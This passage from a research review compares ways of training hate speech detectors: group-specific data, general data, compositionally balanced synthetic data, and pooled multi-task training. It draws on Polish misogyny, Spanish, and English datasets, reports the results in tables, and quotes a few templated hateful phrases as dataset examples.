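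Removing the dominant groups significantly improved the results on two of the seven datasets. Removing the comparison groups also improved them on two, and made them worse on one. Leaving out attacks on dominant groups therefore had no clearer benefit than leaving out attacks on other groups of similar frequency. People may still consider attacks on marginalised groups more serious, and annotators of one dataset did rate them as more severe. That is a reason for a platform to treat these posts differently after detecting them, but it gives little support for separate training data.

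### Misogyny in Polish

Yoder and colleagues' experiment used one small model and English posts. Gajewska (2026), in *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*, similarly asked whether a detector trained on a general dataset of harmful posts would recognise misogyny.

The general data came from BAN-PL, which contains harmless posts from the Polish site Wykop.pl and posts that its moderators had removed. For misogyny, Gajewska collected 867 Facebook comments about a controversy involving Anna Lewandowska, a Polish influencer. 377 comments were misogynous, 44 expressed gender stereotypes without open hostility, and 446 were neutral. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3 labelled every comment, and an expert decided the cases where they disagreed.

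Gajewska then fine-tuned two Polish language models, Polish BERT and HerBERT, on each kind of data. Gajewska also tested two safety classifiers, HerBERT-Guard and Bielik-Guard, without training them on either dataset. Other researchers had already trained these classifiers on several kinds of harmful content, including hate. The scores are macro F1.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on general harmful posts | Tested on misogyny |
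|---|---|---|---|
| Polish BERT | General harmful posts | 0.875 | 0.568 |
| Polish BERT | Misogyny | – | 0.753 |
| HerBERT | General harmful posts | 0.830 | 0.507 |
| HerBERT | Misogyny | – | 0.760 |
| HerBERT-Guard | Earlier safety data | 0.749 | 0.686 |
| Bielik-Guard | Earlier safety data | 0.875 | 0.632 |

The same model scored 0.753 on misogyny comments after training on examples of them, so the difficulty of those comments explains only part of the earlier drop from 0.875 to 0.568. The new examples could also have taught the models about Facebook or this particular controversy, so some of the gain may not come from learning about misogyny.

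Of the two models trained on general data, Polish BERT did worse on the misogynous comments than on the neutral ones, and HerBERT did the reverse. General training data can therefore lead to both missed abuse and wrongful flags.

Results from the safety classifiers make the case for separate data less clear. HerBERT-Guard, which builds on HerBERT, scored 0.179 higher on misogyny than HerBERT trained on the general posts, closing about seven-tenths of the gap to the version trained on misogyny. In another test, models trained on the Polish comments had to distinguish misogyny, stereotyping and neutral comments. HerBERT-Guard did best, with a macro F1 of 0.742 against 0.619 for plain HerBERT, so broad training followed by specific examples worked better than specific examples alone. However, much of that advantage came from the stereotyping class, which would have had only about nine comments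 in the test set.

The corpus has 867 comments, but the paper reports 693 for training, 174 for validation and 174 for testing, which add up to 1,041. The training figure probably includes the validation comments, since 693 and 174 make 867. Either way, the test set has only 174 comments, so chance alone could move an accuracy score by six or seven points in either direction. Training on misogyny raised accuracy by 17 points for Polish BERT and 24 for HerBERT, so chance is unlikely to explain the gains.

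The labels are a more serious limitation. When an expert labelled 100 comments without seeing the models' answers, GPT-5.5 matched the expert on 79 and Grok-4.3 on 73. If both models made the same mistake, nobody corrected it. Some of the benefit of training on the misogyny data may come from learning how the two models label comments.

### Uneven detection in 2026

Newer work confirms that training a detector on examples about a group helps it detect hate against that group. Zhang and colleagues took 12 groups on which Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small language model, did badly. They trained a separate copy for each group on about 2,000 machine-written posts. The average F1 rose from 0.281 to 0.556, and every group's score improved. The score for women went from 0.233 to 0.552, and the score for immigrants from 0.255 to 0.733.

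Men and Christians gained least, at 2.6 and 4.1 points. They also had the lowest own-group scores in Yoder and colleagues' experiment, where their training sets were the smallest. Zhang and colleagues gave every group about the same amount of data, so a shortage of posts can't be the whole explanation.

This experiment gives only limited support to the case for separate data. A single model trained on all 34 groups averaged 0.799 on the same 12 and beat every specialised copy. It had about 67,000 training examples to their 2,000, so the comparison is unfair, but a platform choosing between the detectors would still prefer the general one.

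Large language models from 2026 also treat groups unevenly, even when only the group's name changes. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four of them on sentences from HateCheck, a collection of short test cases for hate speech detectors. They filled 421 sentence templates, 325 of them hateful, with the names of seven groups. All four models averaged more than 95% correct across hateful and harmless cases on HateCheck as a whole. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups, and for DeepSeek Flash the difference was 4.4 points.

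The models' explanations suggest why. They tended to treat "[group] like you" as an attack on a whole group when the group was trans people, but as a remark about one individual when it was women. Hy4 missed the version about women in 30 templates. In 22 of these, its explanation called the statement personal or denied that it attacked a group, yet its explanation for a correct answer about another group mentioned protected status. The pattern is consistent, though a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

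Warner and Hirschberg argued that a detector needs separate examples because each kind of hate uses different language. In Wang and Song's test, only the name of the group differed, and two models still made more mistakes about women. This gives supporters of separate data another argument, that a model may detect an attack on one group but miss the same attack on another. However, the gaps are much smaller than those in the 2022 experiment, and the test sentences are short and simple. Wang and Song didn't train any models, so it is still unclear whether more examples about women would close the gap.

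### What these researchers recommend

None of these researchers recommends a permanently separate detector for every target group. Warner and Hirschberg wanted a model for each stereotype as a step towards a model for all hate speech. The organisers of the misogyny tasks wanted to fill a gap in the research and improve the data on rare kinds of misogyny, such as derailing.

Yoder and colleagues advise developers to check which groups their training data covers. They warn that a detector trained mostly on anti-Black posts would probably do badly on a site where most of the hate is antisemitic. Many widely used datasets don't record the target group, so developers who use them can't check this without further labelling. For future research, Yoder and colleagues suggest, but did not test, choosing training posts more deliberately or combining several detectors that each specialise in a group.

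Gajewska calls training on the specific task the most effective strategy in the Polish experiment, but also concludes that general hate speech and misogyny share features a detector can use. The paper's main recommendation is that developers report how well a detector handles each kind of hate as well as its overall score, and that researchers measure transfer between many more categories, separating the effect of the category from the effects of language and platform.

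## The case for one detector trained on hate in general

If misogyny and other hate speech share features, as the Polish results suggest, a detector might learn those features once and apply them to every group. Calabrese and colleagues give the example of equating people with terrorists, which is derogatory whichever group they belong to. They argue that a detector trained on this attack against Muslims should also recognise it when the target is Hungarians or pregnant women. It would learn to spot an attack and to tell whether the target has a protected characteristic, then combine the two.

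Computer scientists call the ability to handle new combinations of familiar phrases compositional generalisation. A detector with this ability would need much less training data. Forty groups and 20 attacks make 800 combinations, but the detector would have to learn only the 60 groups and attacks themselves. It would also be easier to update when policy changed. If a platform added pregnancy to its list of protected characteristics, the detector would have to learn about one new group and could reuse every attack it had already learned.

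Ordinary labels don't teach a detector to do this, because the label "hateful" doesn't show which words made the post hateful. Calabrese and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that one model, trained on the same labels from different random starting points, can learn entirely different patterns. To fix this, they label the parts of each post.

Some evidence suggests that methods of attack are more widely shared than targets. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) compared online hate in English, Chinese and Malay in Singapore. The targets varied most across languages, the ways of presenting a group as a threat varied less, and the moral language varied least. However, the labels came from language models, and the best of eight models agreed only moderately with human annotators (0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement).

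### An early test of "us and them"

Burnap and Williams (2016), in *Us and them*, looked for a feature that several kinds of hate might share, and chose the us-and-them contrast, which they call othering. To find it, they used a parser, a program that identifies the grammatical links between words. In a tweet about sending "them all" home, for example, the parser links "them" to "home". They gave these links to a simple classifier, along with the words of each tweet and lists of hateful terms.

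Their tweets came from the two weeks after each of three events: Barack Obama's re-election in 2012 for race, the opening of the London Paralympics for disability, and basketball player Jason Collins coming out as gay for sexual orientation. They drew 2,000 tweets at random for each event and dropped those on which the annotators disagreed. That left only 70 hateful tweets about race, 51 about disability and 183 about sexual orientation.

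When Burnap and Williams added the grammatical links to the words and hateful terms the classifier already used, it raised fewer false alarms but missed more hateful tweets. For race, false alarms fell from 13 to 7, while missed hateful tweets rose from 20 to 24. For sexual orientation, false alarms fell from 60 to 25, while missed hateful tweets rose from 105 to 119.

The classifier mostly failed on categories missing from its training data, finding no hateful tweets in four of the six tests. It did best when trained on tweets about Collins and tested on tweets about Obama, where it found 20 of the 70 hateful ones. Collins is Black, and the tweets about him probably included racism as well as homophobia, so this result may owe little to language that different kinds of hate share.

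Burnap and Williams then trained a single classifier on a mixture of the three kinds. Its F1 was 0.68, compared with an average of 0.656 for the separate classifiers. The two figures are hard to compare because the mixture contained 395 hateful tweets, while the three datasets contained only 304 in total. Another version kept a separate label for each category and used the original tweets. It found 148 of the 304 hateful tweets, compared with 141 for the separate classifiers, but it also raised 48 false alarms, compared with their 33. Mixing the data therefore made little difference.

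Othering wasn't a sign of every kind of hate either. It was among the strongest signs of racism and homophobia, but the signs of hate against disabled people were mostly mockery, such as "jokes" and "really drunk".

A follow-up, *‘The Enemy Among Us’* (Alorainy, Burnap and colleagues, 2018), reported more encouraging results from testing classifiers built around othering on unseen datasets. The F1 scores were 0.89 for race, 0.81 for religion, 0.72 for sexual orientation and 0.71 for disability. These classifiers also learned numerical representations of words, so othering may not fully explain the scores.

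### Taking a post apart

Calabrese and colleagues began with PLEAD, a set of 3,535 posts that annotators had invented for Vidgen and colleagues' dataset. Each post comes with labels for the phrases that matter:

- the target, and any protected characteristic the post mentions
- an attack, which can be a dehumanising comparison, a threat or a derogatory opinion
- a hate entity, such as a white supremacist organisation, and any support for hate crimes
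- a negative stance, where the writer rejects a hateful claim.

Once these parts are known, fixed rules decide the class of the post.

| Example | Parts | Class |
|---|---|---|
| "[group] are parasites" | Protected target, comparison | Dehumanising comparison |
| "Artists are parasites" | Unprotected target, comparison | Not hateful |
| "Someone should shoot [group]" | Protected target, threat | Threatening speech |
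| "It's false that [group] are parasites" | Protected target, comparison, negative stance | Not hateful |
| "I admire [hate group]" | Hate entity, support | Support for hate crimes |

A short grammar describes how the parts can fit together:

post → context + targets, or context + statements, or context + targets + statements

The grammar can include any number of targets (groups and hate entities) and statements (attacks, expressions of support and negative stances). It can pair any statement with any target, so it can produce combinations that hardly anyone would write.

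To get those combinations, Calabrese and colleagues chose 40 protected groups and 20 sets of phrases for each kind of attack, treating phrases such as "I want to burn" and "burned" as equivalent. They then used the grammar to generate outlines in which every attack occurs equally often with every group, and every group occurs equally often in each class. For instance, each pairing of a group with a dehumanising comparison has 16 simple outlines. As a result, neither the name of a group nor a phrase like "are terrorists" is enough to predict that a post is hateful.

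A version of the language model Vicuna trained without refusals wrote a draft post from each outline, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo improved it. Calabrese and colleagues threw out about 5% of the outlines because GPT-3.5-Turbo repeatedly left out a required phrase. The 364,261 posts from the remaining outlines make up their synthetic dataset, U-PLEAD.

### Recognising a threat in a new context

The first experiment used only threats, because annotators agree on those most easily. Calabrese and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, to mark the threatening words in a post. They trained one copy on PLEAD and another on a similarly sized sample of U-PLEAD. The scores are F1 on the marked words, out of 100.

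| Trained on | Tested on PLEAD | Tested on U-PLEAD |
|---|---|---|
| PLEAD (written by people) | 73.8 | 56.6 |
| U-PLEAD (balanced) | 73.0 | 76.1 |

The model trained on PLEAD lost 17 points on the balanced posts, mostly by missing threats that appeared in its training data. For instance, it marked "should be shot" in a post about lesbians but missed the same words in one about Indigenous Australians. Machine-written style is unlikely to be the main cause, since the other model also switched between human and machine writing and lost only three points.

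Differences between groups may not explain the whole drop, however. PLEAD's annotators marked only one kind of attack in each post, even if there were several, while many U-PLEAD posts have several marked attacks. A model trained on PLEAD could have learned to leave a threat unmarked when the post also contained an insult, which would lower its score on balanced posts regardless of which group they attacked.

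### New groups and new attacks

For a harder test, Calabrese and colleagues built a benchmark called TARGET. It has eight parts, each with more than 1,000 machine-written posts, and covers groups missing from U-PLEAD, such as pregnant people, veterans, Mongolians and Ukrainians. They compared models trained only on PLEAD with models trained on data in which they had replaced three-quarters of the examples with balanced ones.

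The balanced examples helped the models much more with identifying the parts of a post than with classifying it. Gemma's score for identifying parts rose from 23 to 45, while its classification score rose from about 47 to 50. Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B improved by similar amounts. Even so, Gemma got every part of a post right only 6% of the time.

The gain in classification looks less impressive in the separate tests. The table gives results for the version of Gemma that marks the parts of a post and derives the class from them. "New" means absent from U-PLEAD.

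| Test | Class: PLEAD only | Class: three-quarters balanced | Parts: PLEAD only | Parts: three-quarters balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group, familiar attack | 56.3 | 60.1 | 41.0 | 53.4 |
| Familiar group, new attack | 60.4 | 59.7 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| New group, new attack | 55.4 | 57.4 | 39.0 | 49.4 |
| Attack that the writer rejects | 75.8 | 63.2 | 40.9 | 53.6 |
| New hate entity, familiar support | 20.9 | 30.9 | 10.7 | 33.4 |
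| Familiar hate entity, new support | 55.7 | 59.2 | 26.7 | 51.4 |
| New hate entity, new support | 21.3 | 26.9 | 11.4 | 25.8 |
| Support that the writer rejects | 66.8 | 64.4 | 8.3 | 50.0 |

The overall score is a geometric mean, which gives extra weight to improvements on tests where the score was low. In this table, the whole gain in classification comes from the two tests with new hate entities. The geometric mean of the other six falls slightly, from 61.3 to 60.6. The balanced examples added about four points in the first row, which is the closest match to the original argument, and between one and three points for the other versions of the two models.

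The second row is a little unfair to balanced training. Calabrese and colleagues took the "new" attacks from PLEAD phrases they hadn't used in U-PLEAD, so the PLEAD-only model had probably been trained on some of them.

The fourth row shows a drawback of training on balanced examples. A model trained this way marks more attacks of every kind, including attacks that the writer quotes in order to reject them. If the model misses the rejection, the rules class the post as hateful, so a platform using this detector would remove more replies that defend the targeted group.

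The benchmark's labels are noisy. An expert checked 100 posts from each test and found that 76% were labelled correctly, so even a perfect detector would score only about 76. Wrong labels affect both sets of models and are more likely to hide a difference between them than to create one, but they don't explain why the best overall score is around 50.

### What balanced posts leave out

Calabrese and colleagues also trained models on U-PLEAD alone. On PLEAD's own test posts, the models that mark parts of a post lost nearly 30 points in classification. They lost less than two points when a quarter of the training examples came from PLEAD, but models that output only a class lost about 12 points with the same mixture.

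Balancing removes misleading associations between groups and attacks, but it also removes associations that occur in posts people write and can help a detector interpret an ambiguous phrase. Balanced posts also poorly represent how people usually structure a hateful post. The model trained only on them marked far too many parts and combined them wrongly. Training on synthetic posts alone also gave little or no benefit on TARGET, where Gemma's classification score was 46.8, almost the same as with PLEAD alone.

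So the experiments support training on a mixture of human-written and balanced posts, but not the stronger idea that a detector could learn hate from its abstract parts without realistic examples.

### Whether balanced data is targeted data

Calabrese and colleagues chose their groups in advance and gave each the same share of the data, which is the strictest form of the demand for a minimum share per group. Their detector is general, but its training data is hardly a general dataset in the usual sense.

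A developer can add a group to U-PLEAD without collecting real hateful posts about it, by supplying names for the group and reusing attacks from posts about other groups. But the reused attacks won't include stereotypes specific to the new group. For example, a grammar filled with attacks on immigrants and Jews would never produce a remark about which bathrooms transgender people may use.

In *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, Casula and Tonelli (2024) tested how much equal coverage contributes. They enlarged a set of 1,000 labelled posts to about 31,000 in several ways. In one, language models wrote equal numbers of posts about seven categories. Another, which takes much less computation, added altered copies of the original posts, made by swapping, inserting or deleting words and substituting synonyms. The table gives F1 on hateful posts for the three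 categories that improved most.

| Training data | National origin | Religion | Disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 posts | 0.497 | 0.485 | 0.698 |
| The same posts, repeated | 0.568 | 0.571 | 0.732 |
| Altered copies | 0.582 | 0.601 | 0.799 |
| Altered copies and posts written for each category | 0.596 | 0.628 | 0.808 |

The best method gained 10 to 14 points, but repeating the original posts accounts for most of the gain on national origin and religion. Altered copies, which add no information about any group, account for most of the rest. Posts written for each category added one to three points. Naming the category in the prompt improved results with some language models and worsened them with others.

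This weakens a common argument for targeted data, because a detector may improve on a neglected group just from longer or more varied training. Some of U-PLEAD's benefit may also come from variety rather than balance. Zhang and colleagues believe their machine-written posts teach general patterns, such as derogatory framing, but their training set covers all 34 groups equally, so good scores on those groups could come from the coverage alone.

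### Whether models treat groups alike

A language model represents each post as a vector, a long list of numbers. If hate against different groups produced similar vectors, a general detector would have less to learn. Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025), in *HatePrototypes*, studied this by averaging the vectors of hateful posts and, separately, those of harmless posts. They then labelled each new post according to which average was closer.

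Researchers fine-tuned BERT, a small older language model, on the mostly explicit hate in HateXplain and tested it on posts that imply stereotypes. The model's own classifications had a macro F1 of about 0.43. The score rose to 0.71 when the researchers instead compared BERT's vector for each post with the average vectors of 500 hateful and 500 harmless posts of the new kind, and chose the closer one. A model fine-tuned on the new posts scored 0.82. BERT's vectors had already separated much of the unfamiliar hate from the harmless posts, and the model's errors came mainly from where it placed the boundary between them.

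Averages from as few as 50 posts per class also transferred between datasets. Each dataset covers several groups, so the experiment is better evidence that explicit and implicit hate have something in common than that racism and sexism do. Transfer was weakest for incitement, much of it coded appeals to white solidarity. Models fine-tuned on other datasets classified only 40% to 58% of incitement posts correctly.

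Another approach is to change the group in a sentence and see whether the verdict changes. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, combined 55 hateful phrases with names for 125 groups and ran the sentences through seven moderation systems. The average hate score across the systems was 0.82 for groups defined by sexual orientation, 0.74 for religion, 0.72 for disability and 0.60 for age. Some of the names were slurs, which raised the averages for certain categories. But for the general-purpose language models, the score above which a sentence was classified as hateful also varied by group.

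Studies from 2026 also find that models treat groups unevenly, but their results differ on which groups fare worse. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), all eight models did best on hate against LGBTQ people or Christians and worst on hate against women or Black people. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which estimates how severe a comment must be before a model labels it hateful, found that this threshold was generally higher for comments about gay people. The unevenness therefore seems to depend on the models and test posts, so a developer couldn't fix it by always adding data for the same few groups.

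The newest models come closer to what Calabrese and colleagues want. In Wang and Song's test, changing only the group altered the verdict on 10.5% of the hateful sentence templates for Hy4 Preview, 6.2% for DeepSeek Flash, 2.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.9% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. MiniMax treated the attack almost independently of the group, at least in short, simple sentences. Part of its consistency may come from flagging too readily, since it also flagged 27 of the 173 posts that quote hate speech to challenge it.

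## The case for pooling data about several groups in one model

Pooling keeps the separate datasets for each category of hate but trains one model on all of them. A platform then has one detector to run, and posts about other groups may help the model detect hate against a group with few labelled posts. Pooling also seems to suit posts that attack people for two characteristics at once. The main risk is negative transfer, where training on posts about one group makes the model worse at detecting hate against another.

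### Pooled data compared with general data

*Emotionally Informed Hate Speech Detection* (Chiril, Pamungkas and colleagues, 2021) compared the two kinds of training data on tweets. The pool combined four collections: Waseem, which covers racism and sexism; HatEval, which covers hostility to immigrants and to women; and the datasets from the two 2018 misogyny competitions, IberEval and Evalita. The general data came from Founta and colleagues' dataset and the smaller Davidson dataset.

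Chiril and colleagues trained several kinds of model, from a simple word-based classifier to BERT, on both the pooled data and general data. On the IberEval test tweets, the best model trained on the pool classified 84.8% correctly, against 69.7% for the best one trained on general data. On Evalita the figures were 70.6% and 61.0%. The competition organisers' simple baseline systems had reached 78.3% on IberEval and 60.5% on Evalita, so the best model trained on general data fell below the first baseline and only slightly exceeded the second.

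This result supports pooling less than it seems to, because the pool included the competitions' own training tweets, which the same people had collected and labelled in the same way as the test tweets. A fairer comparison would be with a detector trained on misogyny alone, but Chiril and colleagues didn't train one. The winning systems in the two competitions, which were built to detect misogyny, correctly classified 91.3% of the IberEval tweets and 70.4% of the Evalita tweets. The pooled detector matched one of these systems and did clearly worse than the other.

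### Training the detector to name the category

Multi-task training teaches one model to answer two or more questions about the same post. In Chiril and colleagues' version, one output layer decides whether a tweet is hateful, and another decides whether its topic is racism, sexism, misogyny or hostility to immigrants. The two share all the layers below. The training program adds the two errors together and adjusts the shared layers to reduce the sum:

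total loss = loss on "is it hateful?" + loss on "which category?"

Pooling the data might teach the model to weigh a word differently depending on the topic. For example, "border" could count for more in a tweet about immigrants than in one about women.

For comparison, the researchers trained models to choose directly among eight labels, a hateful and a harmless one for each category. Splitting the work into two tasks changed BERT's F1 by between −0.1 and +4.1 points. The largest gain was on racism, from 0.701 to 0.742, and the score on IberEval hardly changed. The choice of model mattered more. An LSTM, an older kind of neural network, scored 0.835 on racism without a second task.

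Naming the category may also have been too easy to teach the model much about hate. Harmless tweets had a category label too, and the label depended on which dataset the tweet came from, so the model could often succeed by recognising the dataset. Some of its mistakes would make no difference to a moderator, such as classifying a joke comparing women drivers to drunk drivers as sexist when the correct label was misogynistic.

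### Leaving one category out

Chiril and colleagues also trained models on three of the four categories and tested them on the fourth. The table shows the results for a convolutional neural network (CNN), the model that performed best on unseen categories. Average recall is the mean of the share of hateful posts that the detector flags and the share of harmless posts that it does not flag. A detector that never flags anything has an average recall of 0.5.

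| Category tested | F1, category included | F1, category left out | Average recall, included | Average recall, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny | 0.655 | 0.655 | 0.640 | 0.652 |
| Hostility to immigrants | 0.481 | 0.595 | 0.471 | 0.593 |
| Sexism | 0.795 | 0.674 | 0.798 | 0.545 |
| Racism | 0.782 | 0.602 | 0.800 | 0.506 |

The CNN did no worse at detecting misogyny when the misogyny data was left out of its training. Chiril and colleagues conclude that existing data about other kinds of hate can stand in for a kind that has no labelled data. But the remaining training data still included the sexist tweets from Waseem, which also target women. When the researchers trained the CNN only on racism and hostility to immigrants, its F1 on misogyny fell to 0.553 and its average recall to 0.532, which is close to useless.

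The losses on racism and sexism, both from the Waseem data, were much worse than the F1 scores suggest. Comparing the best models in each experiment, Chiril and colleagues put them at 15 to 20 points. However, they calculated these F1 scores from the average precision and average recall of the two classes, which flatters a detector that hardly ever flags anything. Racist tweets make up 14.7% of the Waseem racism set, and the CNN that had not trained on them classified 85.3% of the tweets correctly. If r is the share of racist tweets it flagged and s the share of other tweets it left alone, then

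(r + s) ÷ 2 = 0.506 and 0.147r + 0.853s = 0.853

which gives an r of about 0.01. The detector found roughly one racist tweet in a hundred. The same calculation for sexism gives about 9%. For these two categories, other kinds of hate were no substitute for labelled examples.

### One detector for sexism and racism

In a follow-up, *What Did You Learn To Hate?*, Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues (2023) tested pooling more directly. Using the same collections of tweets, they trained one detector on gender data, one on race data and one on both. The gender pool had 22,618 training tweets and the race pool 14,692.

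The table gives macro F1 out of 100 for RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. The last column is the score of a detector that never flags anything, calculated from the share of hateful tweets in each dataset.

| Test set | Gender data | Race data | Both | Flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny (IberEval) | 92.1 | 38.7 | 92.8 | 34.9 |
| Misogyny (Evalita) | 86.3 | 35.9 | 86.9 | 35.5 |
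| Sexism (Waseem) | 85.7 | 44.0 | 88.5 | 43.8 |
| Hate against women (HatEval) | 52.7 | 37.0 | 53.7 | 35.9 |
| Racism (Waseem) | 46.3 | 85.9 | 88.0 | 46.0 |
| Hate against immigrants (HatEval) | 37.7 | 40.4 | 38.1 | 37.4 |

Without the last column, a score of 39 or 46 could pass for partial success. Take 1,000 tweets from IberEval, of which 465 are misogynous. A detector that flags none of them has an F1 of 0 on the misogynous tweets. On the other 535, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.535, so its F1 is 2 × 0.535 ÷ 1.535, or 0.697. The average of 0 and 0.697 is about 0.35, or 35 out of 100. Training on race data therefore taught RoBERTa almost nothing about misogyny, and its 46 on racism after training on gender data is what it would have scored by doing nothing. (The test tweets may contain a slightly different share of hate from the whole dataset, which would move these baselines by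 a few points.)

Pooling solved this problem with almost no loss in performance. The detector trained on both kinds of data did at least as well as the specialized detector on five of the six test sets, though its gains were small, at most three points. Bourgeade and colleagues repeated the experiment with four other models. Adding race data improved the score on Waseem's sexism data with all five models and made almost no difference on IberEval. Adding gender data improved the score on Waseem's racism data with three models and lowered it with two.

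Even the small gains may not be real, because the two Waseem sets contain the same 11,315 harmless tweets. If the researchers split each set into training and test tweets independently, the pooled detector was tested on some harmless tweets it had already trained on.

Overlap may also explain a much larger gain from pooling the gender datasets with one another. RoBERTa scored 69.6 on the Evalita test when trained on Evalita alone and 86.3 when trained on the gender pool. Most of HatEval's tweets about women came from the two misogyny competitions, so the gender pool may have contained some of Evalita's test tweets. Chiril and colleagues removed duplicates from their HatEval training data, and their best pooled model scored only 0.704 on Evalita.

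Hate against immigrants was the exception in both studies. RoBERTa scored 63.7 on it after training on the two general datasets, but only 38.1 after training on the pool. Even HatEval's own training tweets helped little. HatEval's organisers collected the training and test tweets in different periods, and Bourgeade and colleagues believe the two sets differ too much for a detector trained on the first to do well on the second.

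### Implicit hate against each group

Bourgeade and colleagues then tested their detectors on 6,196 tweets from the Implicit Hate Corpus, a dataset published in 2021. None of the detectors in the table below were trained on it. The figures show the percentage of hateful tweets that another language model, T5, flagged.

| Target group | Tweets | Gender data | Race data | Both | Founta (general) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
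| Muslims | 801 | 1 | 63 | 42 | 82 |
| Black people | 1,391 | 3 | 35 | 23 | 79 |
| Immigrants and refugees | 1,386 | 2 | 53 | 42 | 47 |
| Women and other gender targets | 58 | 33 | 17 | 47 | 41 |
| LGBTQIA people | 87 | 3 | 13 | 22 | 63 |

Adding gender data to race data reduced detection of anti-Muslim tweets from 63% to 42%, and detection of anti-Black tweets fell by a third. This is the clearest sign of negative transfer in the study. The gender data raised the share of hateful tweets in the training data from about 23% to 30%, so a larger share of harmless examples can't be the cause. One possible cause is that the misogyny datasets label any tweet that isn't misogynous as harmless, even if it attacks another group.

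The general Founta dataset did better than the pool for every group except women, which seems to contradict the 2021 result. But every tweet in this test was hateful, so the test couldn't measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. A detector with a lower score may just be more cautious. T5 trained on Founta did reasonably well on Founta's own test tweets, with a macro F1 of 81, so it wasn't flagging indiscriminately there. But we don't know how many harmless tweets about Muslims it would have flagged.

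More data wasn't always better. A detector trained on all eight datasets, including Founta, found 52% of the anti-Muslim tweets, 30 percentage points fewer than the one trained on Founta alone.

### How negative transfer happens, and a remedy

A pooled model usually has a shared encoder, which turns each post into a list of numbers, and a separate output layer for each task. In *Mitigating Negative Transfer with Task Awareness*, Magnossão de Paula, Rosso and Spina (2023) trace negative transfer, in which learning one task hurts performance on another, to the encoder. It produces the same numbers for a post whether the task is to detect sexism or racism. A feature that helps one output layer can be noise for another, and the task with the most data or the hardest examples can dominate training.

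Their remedy is to tell the model which task it is doing, and they tried two ways of doing so:

- The first adds a short description, such as "Sexism detection", to the text of the post, so that the encoder can produce different numbers for each task.
- The second leaves the encoder alone and puts extra layers after it. These layers receive the encoder's numbers and a code for the task, such as (1, 0, 0) for the first of three tasks.

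A platform doesn't need to know in advance what kind of hate a post contains, because it can check the post against each question in turn. The first method requires running the whole model once per question. The second takes less computation because the encoder processes the post only once.

Both methods were tested on three Spanish datasets with BETO, a Spanish version of BERT. The ranges in the table cover different combinations of tasks.

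| Test | Trained alone | Ordinary pooling | Pooling with task information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism (accuracy) | 0.790 | 0.775–0.785 | 0.792–0.809 |
| Toxic language (F1) | 0.620 | 0.593–0.639 | 0.623–0.633 |
| Hate against women and immigrants (macro F1) | 0.764 | 0.773–0.778 | 0.782–0.790 |

Pooling without task information slightly lowered accuracy on sexism, and adding that information more than made up the loss. This pattern fits the theory, but the differences are all small. The sexism scores have a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.7 points, so even the best task-aware model isn't clearly better than the one trained on sexism data alone.

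In a second experiment, which repeatedly divided all the data into new training and test sets, task information raised the score on hate against women and immigrants from about 0.84 to between 0.98 and 0.99. A 14-point gain is hard to believe and may reflect a flaw in the test, since the same method gained only one or two points in the first experiment.

The three datasets differ in what they label as well as in their target groups. One covers sexism in a broad sense, and another covers toxic comments on news about immigration, whether or not the comments are hateful. The experiment is therefore better evidence about combining different labelling tasks than about combining data on different groups.

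### Larger pools in 2026

Most of these experiments covered only two or three kinds of hate. Zhang and colleagues provide the broadest recent test, using machine-written posts about 34 groups. Their pooled detector had far more training data than the 12 specialised ones. It outperformed them most on posts about Christians and men, the groups for which training on posts about the same group had helped least.

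The F1 on posts about Christians was 0.377 after training only on such posts and 0.865 after training on the pool. For posts about men, it rose from 0.411 to 0.845. Pooling helped least with posts about Asian people, where F1 rose from 0.625 to 0.671. The pool also included the posts about the group being tested, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from posts about other groups and how much from extra training of any kind.

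To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, Zhang and colleagues trained another small model, DeBERTa-v3, on datasets of equal size and averaged its F1 score over four benchmarks.

| Training posts | Groups covered | Language models that wrote the posts | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.676 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 8 | 0.689 |
| 2,000 | 34 | 8 | 0.693 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 1 | 0.691 |
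| 10,000 | 34 | 1 | 0.758 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 8 | 0.761 |

With 10,000 posts generated by one language model, increasing the number of groups attacked from five to 34 added nearly seven points. Using eight language models instead of one added seven points without any new groups, so variety in the training data can help even when it isn't variety in the groups attacked. With 2,000 posts, covering 34 groups was hardly better than covering one.

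In a further test, with posts from all eight language models, the average F1 rose from 0.743 with ten groups to 0.756 with 17 and 0.776 with 34. This supports broad coverage, although five groups had reached 0.761 in the earlier test, more than ten or 17 groups did in this one. Which groups a developer includes, or how many posts about each, may matter as much as the number of groups.

These benchmarks cover many groups, so they favour detectors with broad training. Their results apply to a platform with a fixed labelling budget that wants one detector for everything. A campaign group that cares only about misogyny instead needs to know whether its detector would improve if it kept all its posts about women and added posts about other groups. Bourgeade and colleagues' experiment is closer to that case. On three of their four gender test sets, adding race data never raised scores by more than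 about four points. On the fourth, HatEval's tweets about women, the effect ranged from a gain of nearly eight points to a loss of six, depending on the model.

### Which groups to pool

The clusters in Yoder and colleagues' experiment suggest that data on race and religion should pool well, while gender and sexuality would gain less from being pooled with either. *HateSieve* (2024) reports a similar pattern for memes. Detectors trained on memes about COVID-19 or US politics transferred better between those two topics than to a broader collection of racist, sexist, homophobic and religious memes. Combining all three collections still generally improved performance.

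However, a dataset's category is a poor guide to what it will add. In Bourgeade and colleagues' test on implicit hate, a detector trained only on Waseem's racist tweets found 40% of the anti-Muslim tweets, 2% of the anti-Black ones and 1% of those about immigrants. A detector trained on HatEval's tweets about immigrants found 70%, 52% and 67%, respectively. Both datasets would count as "race" in a pool, but the first teaches a detector little about hostility to groups other than Muslims.

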